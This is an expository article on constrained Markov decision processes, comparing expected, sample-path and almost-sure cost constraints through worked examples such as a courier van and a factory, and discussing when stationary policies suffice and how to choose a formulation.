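# Average-cost and almost-sure constraints in Markov decision processes: what each guarantees and how to meet it

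## Background: decisions under chance with a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes, where the aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some cost under a threshold. Network engineers use CMDPs to carry more traffic while keeping delay within promised limits, and machine learning researchers use them to train systems that respect safety limits. The threshold may apply to a long-run average or to a total, and it may bind the mean over many cases or each case separately, so a decision rule that satisfies one version of the constraint can violate another.

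### The model

A courier firm has one delivery van. Each morning the van is either sound or worn, and the driver decides how to spend the day.

| Van in the morning | Driver's choice | Parcels | Cost | Van next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Short round | 40 | €0 | Sound |
| Sound | Long round | 70 | €0 | Sound with probability 0.8, worn with probability 0.2 |
| Worn | Garage | 0 | €300 | Sound |
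| Worn | Drive on | 40 | €50 (extra fuel) | Worn |

The condition of the van is the *state*, and the driver's choice is the *action*. Parcels are the *reward*, and euros are the *cost*. The last column gives the *transition probabilities*. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on today's state and action, not on how the van came to be in that state. A *run* (also called a trajectory or sample path) is one realised sequence of states and actions, such as sound, long round, sound, long round, worn, garage.

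Feinberg and Shwartz point out in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that a decision brings in or uses up resources now and also changes what comes later. The most profitable action today can therefore be a poor choice. For example, the long round earns 30 more parcels than the short one, but one time in five it leads to a worn van.

### Policies

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *stationary* policy chooses actions based only on the current state. For example, the firm could send the van on a long round if it is sound and to the garage if it is worn. Let f be the fraction of mornings on which the van is worn under this policy. In the long run, the van goes from sound to worn as often as it goes back, so 0.2 × (1 − f) = f, which gives f = 1/6. On average, the firm delivers 70 × 5/6 ≈ 58.3 parcels a day and pays 300 × 1/6 = €50 a day. A policy's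 *occupancy measure* is the long-run fraction of time it spends in each state-action pair, here 5/6 on long rounds with a sound van and 1/6 in the garage with a worn one. To get any long-run average reward or cost, multiply each fraction by the reward or cost of its state-action pair and add the results.

Suppose that the firm allows only €40 a day. A stationary policy is *deterministic* if it fixes one action for each state. If the van starts sound, the only deterministic stationary policies that meet the limit keep to short rounds and deliver 40 parcels a day. A *randomised* policy, which chooses between actions by chance, can deliver more. If the driver takes the long round on a sound morning with probability 10/13, about 77%, the van is worn on two mornings in fifteen, the cost is exactly €40 a day and deliveries rise to 54.7 parcels. Randomising helps here because of the constraint.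 Without a constraint, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in a finite model, as Kallenberg (2012) recalls in *Derman's book as inspiration*.

A *history-dependent* policy may use everything that has happened so far. An example is "Take long rounds until the garage has charged €900 in all, and short rounds from then on." No stationary rule can imitate this policy, because a sound van looks the same before and after the third repair. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this type to prove that stationary policies are not enough when no run may exceed a budget. There, moving left brings both reward and damage, and the best policy goes left exactly as often as the budget allows and then goes right.

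Usage is not uniform here. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that some authors take "stationary" to exclude randomisation; below, a stationary policy may randomise.

### Expectation and "almost surely"

The *expected* value of an uncertain quantity is the mean of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and may not equal any of them. If the driver always repairs a worn van, a long round leads to a €300 bill with probability 0.2 and to no bill otherwise, so the expected bill is €60. This describes the average over many such rounds, although no single round leads to a €60 bill.

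*Almost surely* means with probability one. Suppose the driver takes the long round every day for as long as the van stays sound. The chance that it is still sound is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, after 10 rounds and about two in ten billion after 100. This chance tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, so the van almost surely wears out eventually. The model still allows a van that lasts for ever, because the van can survive each round. Similarly, when a fair coin is tossed endlessly, some sequence of heads and tails must occur even though each particular sequence has probability zero.

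The difference between "probability zero" and "impossible" matters for a limit on long-run average cost, but not for a limit on total cost in a finite model where costs are never negative. A long-run average depends on the whole infinite run, so a policy can meet a limit on it almost surely even though some possible runs, with total probability zero, break it. If a run's total cost exceeds the budget, it does so after finitely many steps, and in a finite model any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. A policy that keeps the total within budget almost surely therefore keeps it within budget on every possible run.

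### The four constraints

Anyone who sets a limit on cost must decide which costs to add up and, separately, whether the limit applies to the average over all runs or to each run.

| | Mean of all runs | Each run, with probability one |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average cost, threshold *b* | Expected average constraint | Sample-path average constraint |
| Total cost, budget *B* | Expected budget constraint | Almost-sure budget constraint |

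For the formulas, let $c(s_t,a_t)\ge 0$ be the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and let $\pi$ be the policy. The symbols $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ and $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ stand for expectation and probability over the runs that the policy produces. The expected average constraint is

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b .$$

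The sample-path average constraint drops the expectation and puts the limit on the run itself:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\le b\right)=1 .$$

The definition uses the "lim sup" because the average never converges under some policies. The lim sup is the highest level to which the average keeps returning, which makes it the cautious choice for a cost. Kallenberg's definition uses the lowest such level. For a stationary policy in a finite model, the average converges and the two definitions agree.

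The expected budget constraint limits the mean of the total, which equals the sum of the mean costs of the steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le B ,$$

where $\gamma=1$ gives the plain total and $\gamma<1$ the discounted one. The almost-sure budget constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(s_t,a_t)\le B\right)=1 .$$

In Castellano and colleagues' version, each step causes either zero or one unit of damage, and *B* is the maximum total damage allowed in a run.

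Discounting multiplies a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the sum over an endless run stays finite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give two natural interpretations of $\gamma$: a preference for the near future, as with money and interest, or a fixed chance $1-\gamma$ at every step that something outside the decision-maker's control ends the process. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, note that the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, a steady €50 a day has a discounted total of €5,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, and multiplying that total by $1-\gamma=0.01$ gives the daily average of €50.

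A plain budget suits tasks that end, or policies that stop incurring cost. The van that alternates between long rounds and the garage costs €50 a day forever, so it will eventually exhaust any budget. The driver who switches to short rounds after spending €900 never spends more than €900. Castellano and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state in which nothing further happens.

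Constraints that limit the probability of a breach, or the mean cost of the worst few per cent of runs, fall between the two columns of the table.

Papers also differ in how they write the same constraint. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) requires a useful quantity to stay above a floor, while other papers require a cost to stay below a ceiling; a change of sign turns one into the other. The phrase "average cost" is more confusing, because authors use it both for an average over time and for an average over runs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) opens with the example of a wireless sensor that must keep its average power consumption, the sum of the power used at each step divided by the number of steps, within a limit. That is an average over time within one run. The constraint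 in the paper's formal model also takes the expectation over runs, which makes it an expected average constraint. Below, "long-run average" always means an average over time, and "expected" and "mean over runs" refer to an average over runs.

### How the states connect

Where a run can get stuck largely determines whether these distinctions matter in a given model. Under a given policy, a *recurrent class* is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. States outside every recurrent class are *transient*, meaning that a run visits them only for a while, if at all. Under "long round if sound, garage if worn", the van's two states form one recurrent class. Under "short round if sound, drive on if worn", there are two classes, since a sound van stays sound and a worn van stays worn. The long-run cost of that second policy is €0 a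 day in one class and €50 in the other, so it depends on the van's condition on the first morning.

A model is *unichain* if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. The van model becomes unichain if the firm forbids driving on with a worn van. Every worn van then goes to the garage, and whatever the driver does with a sound van, all runs end up in the same recurrent class.

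A model is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy can lead from one to the other. The original van model is communicating because long rounds eventually turn a sound van into a worn one, and the garage turns it back. It is not unichain, though, because of the policy with two recurrent classes. The unichain condition is often much harder to meet because it must hold for every policy. Kallenberg gives an example with three states in a row, where each action either stays put or moves to an adjacent state. The decision-maker can get from any state to any other, but the policy that always stays put has three recurrent classes.

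*Weakly communicating* models allow extra states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Suppose the van starts out factory-new and loses that condition within its first week whatever the driver does. No policy can make it new again, so the model is no longer communicating, but the remaining states can still be reached from one another. All unichain and communicating models are weakly communicating.

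A model is *multichain* if some stationary policy has several recurrent classes. By this definition the original van model is both communicating and multichain. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that other authors use "multichain" more loosely, for any model they make no assumptions about.

A model with irreversible events may not be weakly communicating. Suppose each long round carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash that writes off the van, while short rounds are safe. A driver who makes only short rounds keeps working forever, but one who makes only long rounds will almost surely crash eventually, and no policy leads back from the wreck. If every day on the road carried some risk of a crash, the model would be unichain again, but the wreck would be its only recurrent class, so long-run averages would describe only the wreck.

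Much of the theory, especially on learning, assumes that the model is *ergodic*, meaning that under every policy all the states form one recurrent class and the process does not return to them in a fixed cycle. Such assumptions can be hard to check. Kallenberg reports that testing whether a model is communicating is computationally easy, but testing whether it is unichain is in general NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the model grows.

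### From operations research to safe reinforcement learning

The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. In the 1940s and 1950s, Richard Bellman and others developed dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working backwards from its end. Feinberg and Shwartz date the systematic study of Markov decision processes from Ronald Howard's 1960 book. In the same year, D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne published ways to solve these problems by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear limits. A limit on cost is easy to add in that form. Kallenberg traces the constrained version to a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Kallenberg gives stock-keeping as a natural use, where a firm wants to minimise its total costs while keeping shortages below a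 given level.

These early constraints applied to expected averages. In 1989, Ross and Varadarajan studied constraints on sample-path averages for communicating models in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. Two years later, they extended this work to multichain models in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*.

Much of the demand for constrained Markov decision processes came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, each with its own requirements on delay and loss. Users can obtain a contract that guarantees such bounds for a whole session. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, published in March 1999, is still the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as covering a single controller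 with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Judging by the table of contents, most of the book is about expected costs.

Safe reinforcement learning later adopted the framework. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error when the transition probabilities are unknown, and its safe variant also tries to respect limits on harm. Yu and colleagues list autonomous driving, robotics, healthcare and large language models among the applications that researchers now formulate as CMDPs, and cite Altman's book as the reference. Castellano and colleagues observed in 2021 that most work in safe reinforcement learning also relied on constraints in expectation, and that the usual methods guaranteed compliance only in the limit of long training and did not bound the number of violations along the way.

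## What each constraint permits, and when they coincide

A factory makes one unit of profit and one unit of pollution each day it runs. The owner may close it on any day but can never reopen it. As a Markov decision process, the factory has two states, *s* (running) and *t* (closed). Each step in *s* has reward 1 and cost 1, and the agent may stay or move to *t*. Each step in *t* has reward 0 and cost 0, and the agent cannot leave. The factory starts in *s*, and the long-run average cost must not exceed 0.5.

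If a run stays in *s* forever, its average reward and average cost are both 1. If it leaves, however late, both averages are 0, because it spends only finitely many steps in *s* and infinitely many in *t*.

### One coin for the whole run

Let *q* be the probability that the agent never leaves *s*. The expected average cost and expected average reward are then both *q*. The expected average constraint allows any *q* up to 0.5, so the best possible expected average reward is 0.5. The agent can achieve this by tossing a fair coin before the first step, staying forever on heads and leaving at once on tails. Half of the runs then have an average cost of 1, which is twice the limit, and the other half have an average cost of 0.

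The sample-path average constraint requires the process to leave *s* with probability one, so *q* must be 0 and the best possible reward is 0. Relaxing the threshold does not increase this reward until the threshold reaches 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the optimum is 0.99 under the expected constraint but still 0 under the sample-path constraint.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the same gap with a file-hosting service. Each user has a 20% chance of connecting at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of connecting at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, so the service would meet a requirement that the expected speed be at least 400 kB per second, even though four in five users get 20 kB per second.

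### Why stationary policies fall short

A stationary policy leaves *s* with a fixed probability *p* at each step it spends there. If *p* is 0, the run stays in *s* forever and breaks the limit. If *p* is positive, however small, the run almost surely leaves eventually and earns 0. So every stationary policy that meets the expected constraint earns 0, while the coin policy earns 0.5.

The coin policy works because the agent remembers the toss, which takes one bit of memory. The agent could instead use a clock, leaving with probability 0.5 at the first step and with probability 0 at every later step. It also needs to randomise. The agent's choices are the only source of chance in this model, so a policy that never randomises produces a single run, with a cost of either 0 or 1.

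Brázdil and colleagues use an almost identical model to show that a policy needs both memory and randomness even to come within 0.1 of the target. The example refuted an earlier paper's claim that stationary randomised policies could approximate every achievable combination of expected averages. They also prove that two memory states always suffice in a finite model, however many averages the requirement involves. In the first state, the policy steers the run towards the parts of the model where it should end up. It then switches at random to the second, in which it stays in one part and takes each action with the right long-run frequency.

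*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from requiring a stationary policy can be almost total. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent tries to reach a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a hazard under a limit. In the paper's version, a run that enters the goal or the hazard never leaves it, so the probability of ending up in each equals the expected long-run fraction of time spent there. The problem is therefore a CMDP with an expected average constraint.

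Their smallest example has a waiting state, a goal and a hazard. At each step the agent either waits, which is safe, or makes an attempt. Each attempt has a 0.9 probability of changing nothing and a 0.1 probability of ending the run. When a run ends, it ends in the hazard with probability β and in the goal with probability 1 − β. If β = 0.1 and the probability of entering the hazard must not exceed 0.09, any stationary policy that makes attempts breaks the limit, because it keeps making them until one ends the run and so enters the hazard with probability 0.1. The only stationary policy that complies waits forever and never reaches the goal.

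The agent does far better with a one-time lottery. With probability 0.9 it makes attempts until the run ends, and otherwise it waits forever. It then enters the hazard with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals the limit, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With β = 0.01 and a limit of 0.0099, the same kind of lottery gives a 0.98 probability of reaching the goal, while every stationary policy that meets the limit gives a probability of 0.

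The gap is smaller in a six-state example from the same paper, where the run must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.85. A stationary policy built by the standard method reaches the goal with probability 0.38, compared with 0.54 for a policy that switches once, at random, between two stationary policies.

### Haviv's objection: optimal at the start, in breach later

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to, so dynamic programming can work backwards. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that the principle can fail under an expected constraint, even when the optimal policy is unique.

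In the factory example, suppose the coin comes up "stay". The agent is still in *s*, and its policy is now to stay forever at a cost of 1 per step. Judged from the current state, this plan violates the limit of 0.5. An agent that solved the problem again at every step would toss a new coin each time and so leave with probability 0.5 at each step. That is a stationary policy, and it earns 0. To earn 0.5, the agent has to commit to the result of its first toss.

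Haviv's own example goes wrong in the opposite direction, through too much caution. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, set it out in numbers. The process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in "bad" states, in expectation. Half of the runs go straight to a dead end, where they earn nothing and spend 20% of their time in bad states. The other half reach a state *y*, where the agent has two options:

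- a modest one that pays $10 per step, with 5% of the time in bad states;
- a lucrative one that pays $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

The modest option brings the expected share of bad states to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, just within the limit. The lucrative option brings it to 15%, so the agent must choose the modest one. An agent that started in *y* would choose the lucrative option, because its share of bad states would be 10%, below the 12.5% limit. The agent that arrives in *y* instead gives up half its income because of a dead end it can no longer enter.

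Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Suppose a run reaches state *y* with probability *p*, and the runs that go elsewhere have an average cost of *c*. If the original limit is *b*, the limit that applies from *y* onwards is

$$b_y=\frac{b-(1-p)\,c}{p}.$$

The optimal policy is still optimal from *y* with this new limit. The limit becomes tighter if the other runs cost more than *b* and looser if they cost less.

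The looser case can become absurd. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, in expectation, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, the person is broke 20% of the time even when living carefully. If the chance of winning is 1%, the formula sets the winner's limit at 10.2, or 1,020% of the time, so the winner is effectively unconstrained. They calculate that the optimal policy is to squander the prize whenever the chance of winning is below one in eleven.

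| Situation | Original limit | Probability of getting there | Average cost of the other runs | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, coin said "stay" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Haviv's state *y* | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Lottery winner | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, consider this repair unsatisfactory because a safety guarantee should not change with past outcomes. Chong and colleagues concede much the same about their own result and link the problem to "time consistency", the requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

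The objection is strong when each run is a separate person or machine that needs protection, but much weaker when the limit applies to a pool. A firm with a thousand such factories and a cap on their combined pollution can meet the cap by running 500 and closing 500. The running factories are not in breach, even though each exceeds the average.

Haviv's remedy was to use the sample-path constraint instead. Suppose a policy meets this constraint from the start and has a positive probability of reaching state *y* after *t* steps. The cost of those *t* steps, divided by the length of the run, tends to zero as the run gets longer, so the rest of the run has the same long-run average as the whole. If the rest had a positive probability of breaking the limit, so would the whole run. The policy therefore meets the same limit when judged from *y*. In the factory, the agent must eventually leave *s*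 whatever has happened so far, and a lottery winner may no longer squander the prize in a way that leaves them broke more than 30% of the time.

The drawback of this consistency is that no policy meets the sample-path constraint in Haviv's example, because half of the runs enter the dead end and spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Haviv noted this, as did Chong and colleagues later, who advise constraining only what a decision can influence. If the limit applies to the two options in *y* and not to the dead end, the agent chooses the lucrative option, whether it started in *y* or arrived there.

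### The sample-path constraint implies the expected one

With bounded costs, every policy that meets the sample-path average constraint also meets the expected one. Let

$$X_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)$$

be the average cost of a run over its first *T* steps, and suppose that every single cost lies between 0 and some number *M*. Then $X_T$ also lies between 0 and *M*.

The proof uses Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of expectations. For random quantities that are never negative, the expectation of the lim inf is at most the lim inf of the expectations. (The lim inf is the counterpart of the lim sup: the lowest level to which a sequence keeps returning.) The quantity $M-X_T$ is never negative, so the lemma gives

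$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\liminf_{T\to\infty}(M-X_T)\right]\le\liminf_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi[M-X_T].$$

A minus sign turns a lim inf into a lim sup, so the left side equals $M-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\limsup X_T]$ and the right side equals $M-\limsup\mathbb{E}_\pi[X_T]$. Cancelling *M* and rearranging gives the "reverse" form of the lemma:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi[X_T]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\limsup_{T\to\infty}X_T\right].$$

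The sample-path constraint requires $\limsup X_T\le b$ with probability one. Then $\mathbb{E}[\limsup X_T]\le b$, so the inequality above gives $\limsup \mathbb{E}[X_T]\le b$, which is the expected constraint. The converse fails, because the coin policy in the factory meets the expected constraint while half of its runs violate the sample-path one.

The best reward under the expected constraint is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy that meets the sample-path constraint.

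The proof needs bounded costs, which a finite model always has. Without them the implication can fail. For example, a gamble might end with probability 0.5 at each step and require a player who survives *t* steps to pay 2ᵗ at step *t*. The player survives *t* steps with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the expected cost is 1 at every step, and the expected average is also 1. But a run almost surely ends after finitely many payments, so its long-run average is 0. Work on unbounded models therefore needs extra assumptions. *Markov control processes with pathwise constraints* (2010), which allows unbounded rewards and continuous states, approaches the per-run problem by first giving conditions under which the expected problem has an optimal policy.

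### When the two constraints agree

In a finite model, the two constraints are equivalent for any stationary policy with a single recurrent class. By the ergodic theorem for Markov chains, the fraction of time a run spends in each state-action pair converges, with probability one, to the policy's occupancy measure, which is the same for every run. Time spent in transient states does not affect this limit. The long-run average cost of almost every run is therefore the same constant, the sum of the costs weighted by the occupancy measure. Since the costs are bounded, the expected average cost also converges to this constant, by the dominated convergence theorem. Each constraint then requires only that the constant be at most *b*.

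A stationary policy with several recurrent classes separates the two constraints in a simple way. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a run ends up in class *k*, and let $c_k$ be the long-run average cost there. The expected constraint requires

$$\sum_k p_k c_k\le b,$$

while the sample-path constraint requires $c_k\le b$ for every class that a run has any chance of entering. Chong and colleagues point out that, in some models, a planner can get the effect of a sample-path constraint by imposing a separate expected constraint on each such part of the model.

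A policy that is not stationary can meet the average-cost constraint but violate the almost-sure one, even in a unichain model. The courier van is an example when the limit is €40 a day and a worn van always goes to the garage. If the driver takes the long round on 10 of every 13 mornings when the van is sound, the average cost is €40 a day in almost every run, and the van delivers an average of 54.7 parcels a day. The firm could instead draw lots once, on the first morning, so that the driver takes long rounds forever with probability 0.8, at €50 a day, and only short rounds with probability 0.2, at no cost. The expected cost and number of parcels are the same, but four runs in five exceed the limit.

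The two policies have the same expected occupancy measure, with two-thirds of days on long rounds, a fifth on short rounds and the rest in the garage. They differ in whether the mixing happens within each run or only across runs. In a unichain model, the firm can replace a policy that mixes across runs with a stationary one that mixes within each run and has the same expected occupancy measure. The firm therefore loses no reward by making every run comply, so both constraints have the same optimum.

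In the original factory, no such replacement exists, because a run cannot spend half its time in *s* and half in *t*. One does exist if the owner can reopen the factory for free. Suppose the agent leaves *s* with probability ε at each step and returns from *t* with the same probability. Almost every run then spends half its time in each state in the long run, so its average reward and average cost are both 0.5. This policy is stationary, meets both constraints, and earns as much as the coin policy.

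With the way back, every state can be reached from every other, so the model is communicating, though still not unichain. Brázdil and colleagues prove that in any communicating model, what policies can achieve in expectation corresponds to what they can achieve in almost every run.

Ross and Varadarajan compared the two criteria in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). They found that the criteria are equivalent for certain classes of models, but that the permitted policies and the optimal policies differ in many nontrivial problems. The table combines their findings with the 1991 extension in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* and with the results of Brázdil and colleagues. It assumes that at least one policy meets the constraint.

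| Model | Expected average constraint | Sample-path average constraint | Same best reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Some stationary policy is optimal | Some stationary policy is optimal | Yes |
| Communicating | Stationary policies come as close to the optimum as desired | Stationary policies come as close to the optimum as desired | Yes |
| Multichain, in general | All stationary policies may fall far short | Stationary policies come as close to the optimum as desired | Not always |

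The last row shows that the stricter constraint needs simpler policies. Under the expected constraint, a policy may have to control how many runs end up in each part of the model, as the coin did for the factory. Under the sample-path constraint, low-cost runs cannot make up for high-cost ones, so a policy does not need to remember a coin flip for this purpose.

Sometimes a stationary policy can get as close as desired to the optimum but never reach it. Suppose that reopening the factory costs 1 each time and brings no reward on that day. An agent that leaves *s* with probability 0.01 can spend 49.5% of its time there, because reopening uses up the rest of the allowance. If it leaves with probability 0.001, it can spend 49.95% of its time there. No stationary policy earns exactly 0.5, because the agent must keep moving and every return costs something. A policy with a counter can earn 0.5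 by keeping the factory open for one day and closed for one, then open for two and closed for two, then three of each, and so on. The reopenings become so rare that their effect on the average vanishes. Such a policy needs unlimited memory to count ever longer stays. Brázdil and colleagues show that exact optimality can require unlimited memory when the limit applies to each run.

Misra and colleagues observe that most research on learning in constrained models assumes the model is unichain. Haviv's counterexample does not arise in unichain models. But the assumption does not suit safety problems in which the goal and the hazard are both permanent, because these models have at least two recurrent classes. Misra and colleagues warn that naive use of Bellman-based algorithms in such models can produce policies that satisfy the constraints but are needlessly conservative.

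### What both long-run averages leave open

A policy can meet the sample-path constraint and still exceed the threshold for a very long time. In the factory with free reopening, every ε above 0 satisfies both constraints and earns 0.5, but costs in the first few years depend heavily on ε. With ε = 0.001, a run that starts in *s* stays there for its first 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so more than a third of runs have an average cost of 1 over this period, twice the limit. The expected average over the first 1,000 steps is about 0.72, which is also above the limit, and the expected constraint does not prevent this.

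The excess shrinks slowly. After 100,000 steps, the average cost of a run still has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and about one run in six is above 0.55. With ε = 0.5, the state at each step is like a fresh coin toss, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.05 after 100 steps. If the agent switches at every step (ε = 1), the average after *T* steps never exceeds 0.5 by more than 1/(2*T*). Despite these differences in speed, each constraint is met either by all of these policies or by none of them.

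Random variation in costs can also put a compliant policy over the limit, even without slow switching. Suppose that each step independently costs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and that the limit is 0.3. By the law of large numbers, almost every run has a long-run average of exactly 0.3, so the policy complies. At step 1,000, however, about half of the runs are over the limit. The standard deviation of the average at that point is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, so about one run in six is above 0.3145. Almost every run goes over the limit infinitely often, by amounts that shrink toward zero.

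A margin reduces the share of runs that are over the limit at a given step. If the probability of a cost at each step is 0.27 instead of 0.3, fewer than 2% of runs are over the limit at step 1,000. Neither constraint requires this margin, so adding it is the designer's choice.

Finally, a finite period of high cost never violates a constraint on the long-run average. In the original factory, the policy "run for a million days, then close" meets the sample-path constraint. The average cost is 1 on the day of closure and takes another million days to fall to 0.5, but its limit is 0, so the policy would meet the constraint even if the threshold were 0.

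Costs may also continue forever if they become rare enough. A run that incurs a cost of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has 20 such costs in its first million steps and infinitely many in all, yet its long-run average is 0. If each cost stands for an accident, a limit of zero on the long-run average allows an unlimited number of accidents. It also allows a single catastrophe of any finite size, since its contribution to the average shrinks to 0 as the run continues. An almost-sure budget constraint limits such costs because it applies to the total cost of a run rather than the average.

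## Choosing the constraint that a requirement calls for

People usually state a limit in ordinary language, such as "at most 2 watts on average" or "no failed landings". To turn it into a constraint, a designer can ask four questions in order:

1. Can one run's saving make good another run's excess? If so, an expected constraint is enough. If not, the limit must apply to each run.
2. Can a later saving in the same run make good an earlier excess? If so, limit the long-run average. If not, limit the total.
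3. Is there a level of total harm that no run may pass? If so, that level is the budget of an almost-sure constraint. A model can have this constraint as well as a limit on an average.
4. Does any policy meet a probability-one limit at all? If not, the designer has to accept some breaches, and can limit how often they happen or how bad they are.

The answers depend more on the purpose of the limit than on its wording.

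### Savings in another run

The file-hosting service described by Brázdil and colleagues has a mean speed of 416 kB per second. No user gets that speed, but the operator needs the figure to plan capacity, because a thousand simultaneous users download about 416 MB per second in total. A single user cares more about the probability of a reasonably fast connection, and the probability of getting at least 1,500 kB per second is 20%. One user's fast connection does not make up for another's slow one, so a promise to users has to apply to each run.

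*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) describes a vendor who decides each year whether to send a customer a catalogue. Each customer has a low or high rank. That rank and whether they receive a catalogue affect how much they spend and their next rank. The vendor wants to maximize expected profit without exceeding a given frequency of catalogues.

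Suppose this frequency is one catalogue every two years. If the limit comes from the printing budget, an expected average constraint is enough, and the vendor may send a catalogue every year to half of the customers and none to the others. If the vendor has promised each customer not to send more, that policy breaks the promise to half of them. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the limit to each customer and require it to hold almost surely, which makes it a sample-path average constraint.

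### Savings later in the same run

A radio transmitter that sends at higher power clears its queue faster but uses more energy. Suppose its average power must not exceed 2 watts. If the limit comes from the operator's electricity bill, an expected average constraint fits, because quiet hours make up for busy ones and one transmitter's saving makes up for another's excess. If each transmitter has its own solar panel, which supplies 2 watts on average, the limit must hold in each run.

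Even a sample-path average constraint does not account for the size of the battery. At 5 watts, a 10 watt-hour battery runs out after 3 hours and 20 minutes, because the panel replaces only 2 of the 5 watts. Saving energy afterwards does not undo the outage. To prevent it, the designer has to include the battery's charge in the state and treat an empty battery as a cost. If nobody can recharge the battery, the limit should apply to total energy.

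*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (Luo and Pappas, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the constraint limits how often a device transmits. The device monitors several sources, such as the condition of a remotely controlled vehicle, and can report on one of them in each time slot. Errors about emergencies are penalized more than errors about normal operation. The device can make up for transmitting in one slot by staying silent in another, so a long-run average is a suitable constraint. The paper limits the expected value of this average over runs. In its simulations, transmitting all the time had little or no benefit over well-timed transmissions within the limit.

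Some requirements limit each step separately, so a later step cannot make up for an excess. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit for a minute cannot undo the violation by driving slowly for the next minute. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven constraints for runs of fixed length, three of which apply to every step separately. It also shows that an almost-sure budget is a special case of a limit on each step, in which the cost of a step must not exceed what is left of the budget. If the budget is 25 and the run has already spent 18, the next step may cost at most 7.

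### Harm that no run may pass

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses aircraft landings to illustrate why a limit might have to hold with probability one. It argues that a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough. At an airport with 500 landings a day, that would mean an average of five failures a day. Smooth landings by other aircraft do not make up for a crash, and neither do later landings by the same airline. The first three questions therefore lead to an almost-sure budget of zero crashes.

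The answer to the fourth question may rule this budget out. An aircraft in the air has to land, and if the model gives positive probability to a gust that no pilot could handle, the only policy that meets the limit is to stay on the ground. If the flights are to go ahead, the designer needs a constraint that tolerates a few breaches.

### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

Let *C* be the total cost of a run and *B* the budget. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run exceeds the budget:

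$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>B)\le\delta .$$

With δ = 0, this is the almost-sure budget constraint. Researchers also call the general form a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint, a term from finance used in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). The value at risk is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most δ, and the constraint requires this level to be at most *B*.

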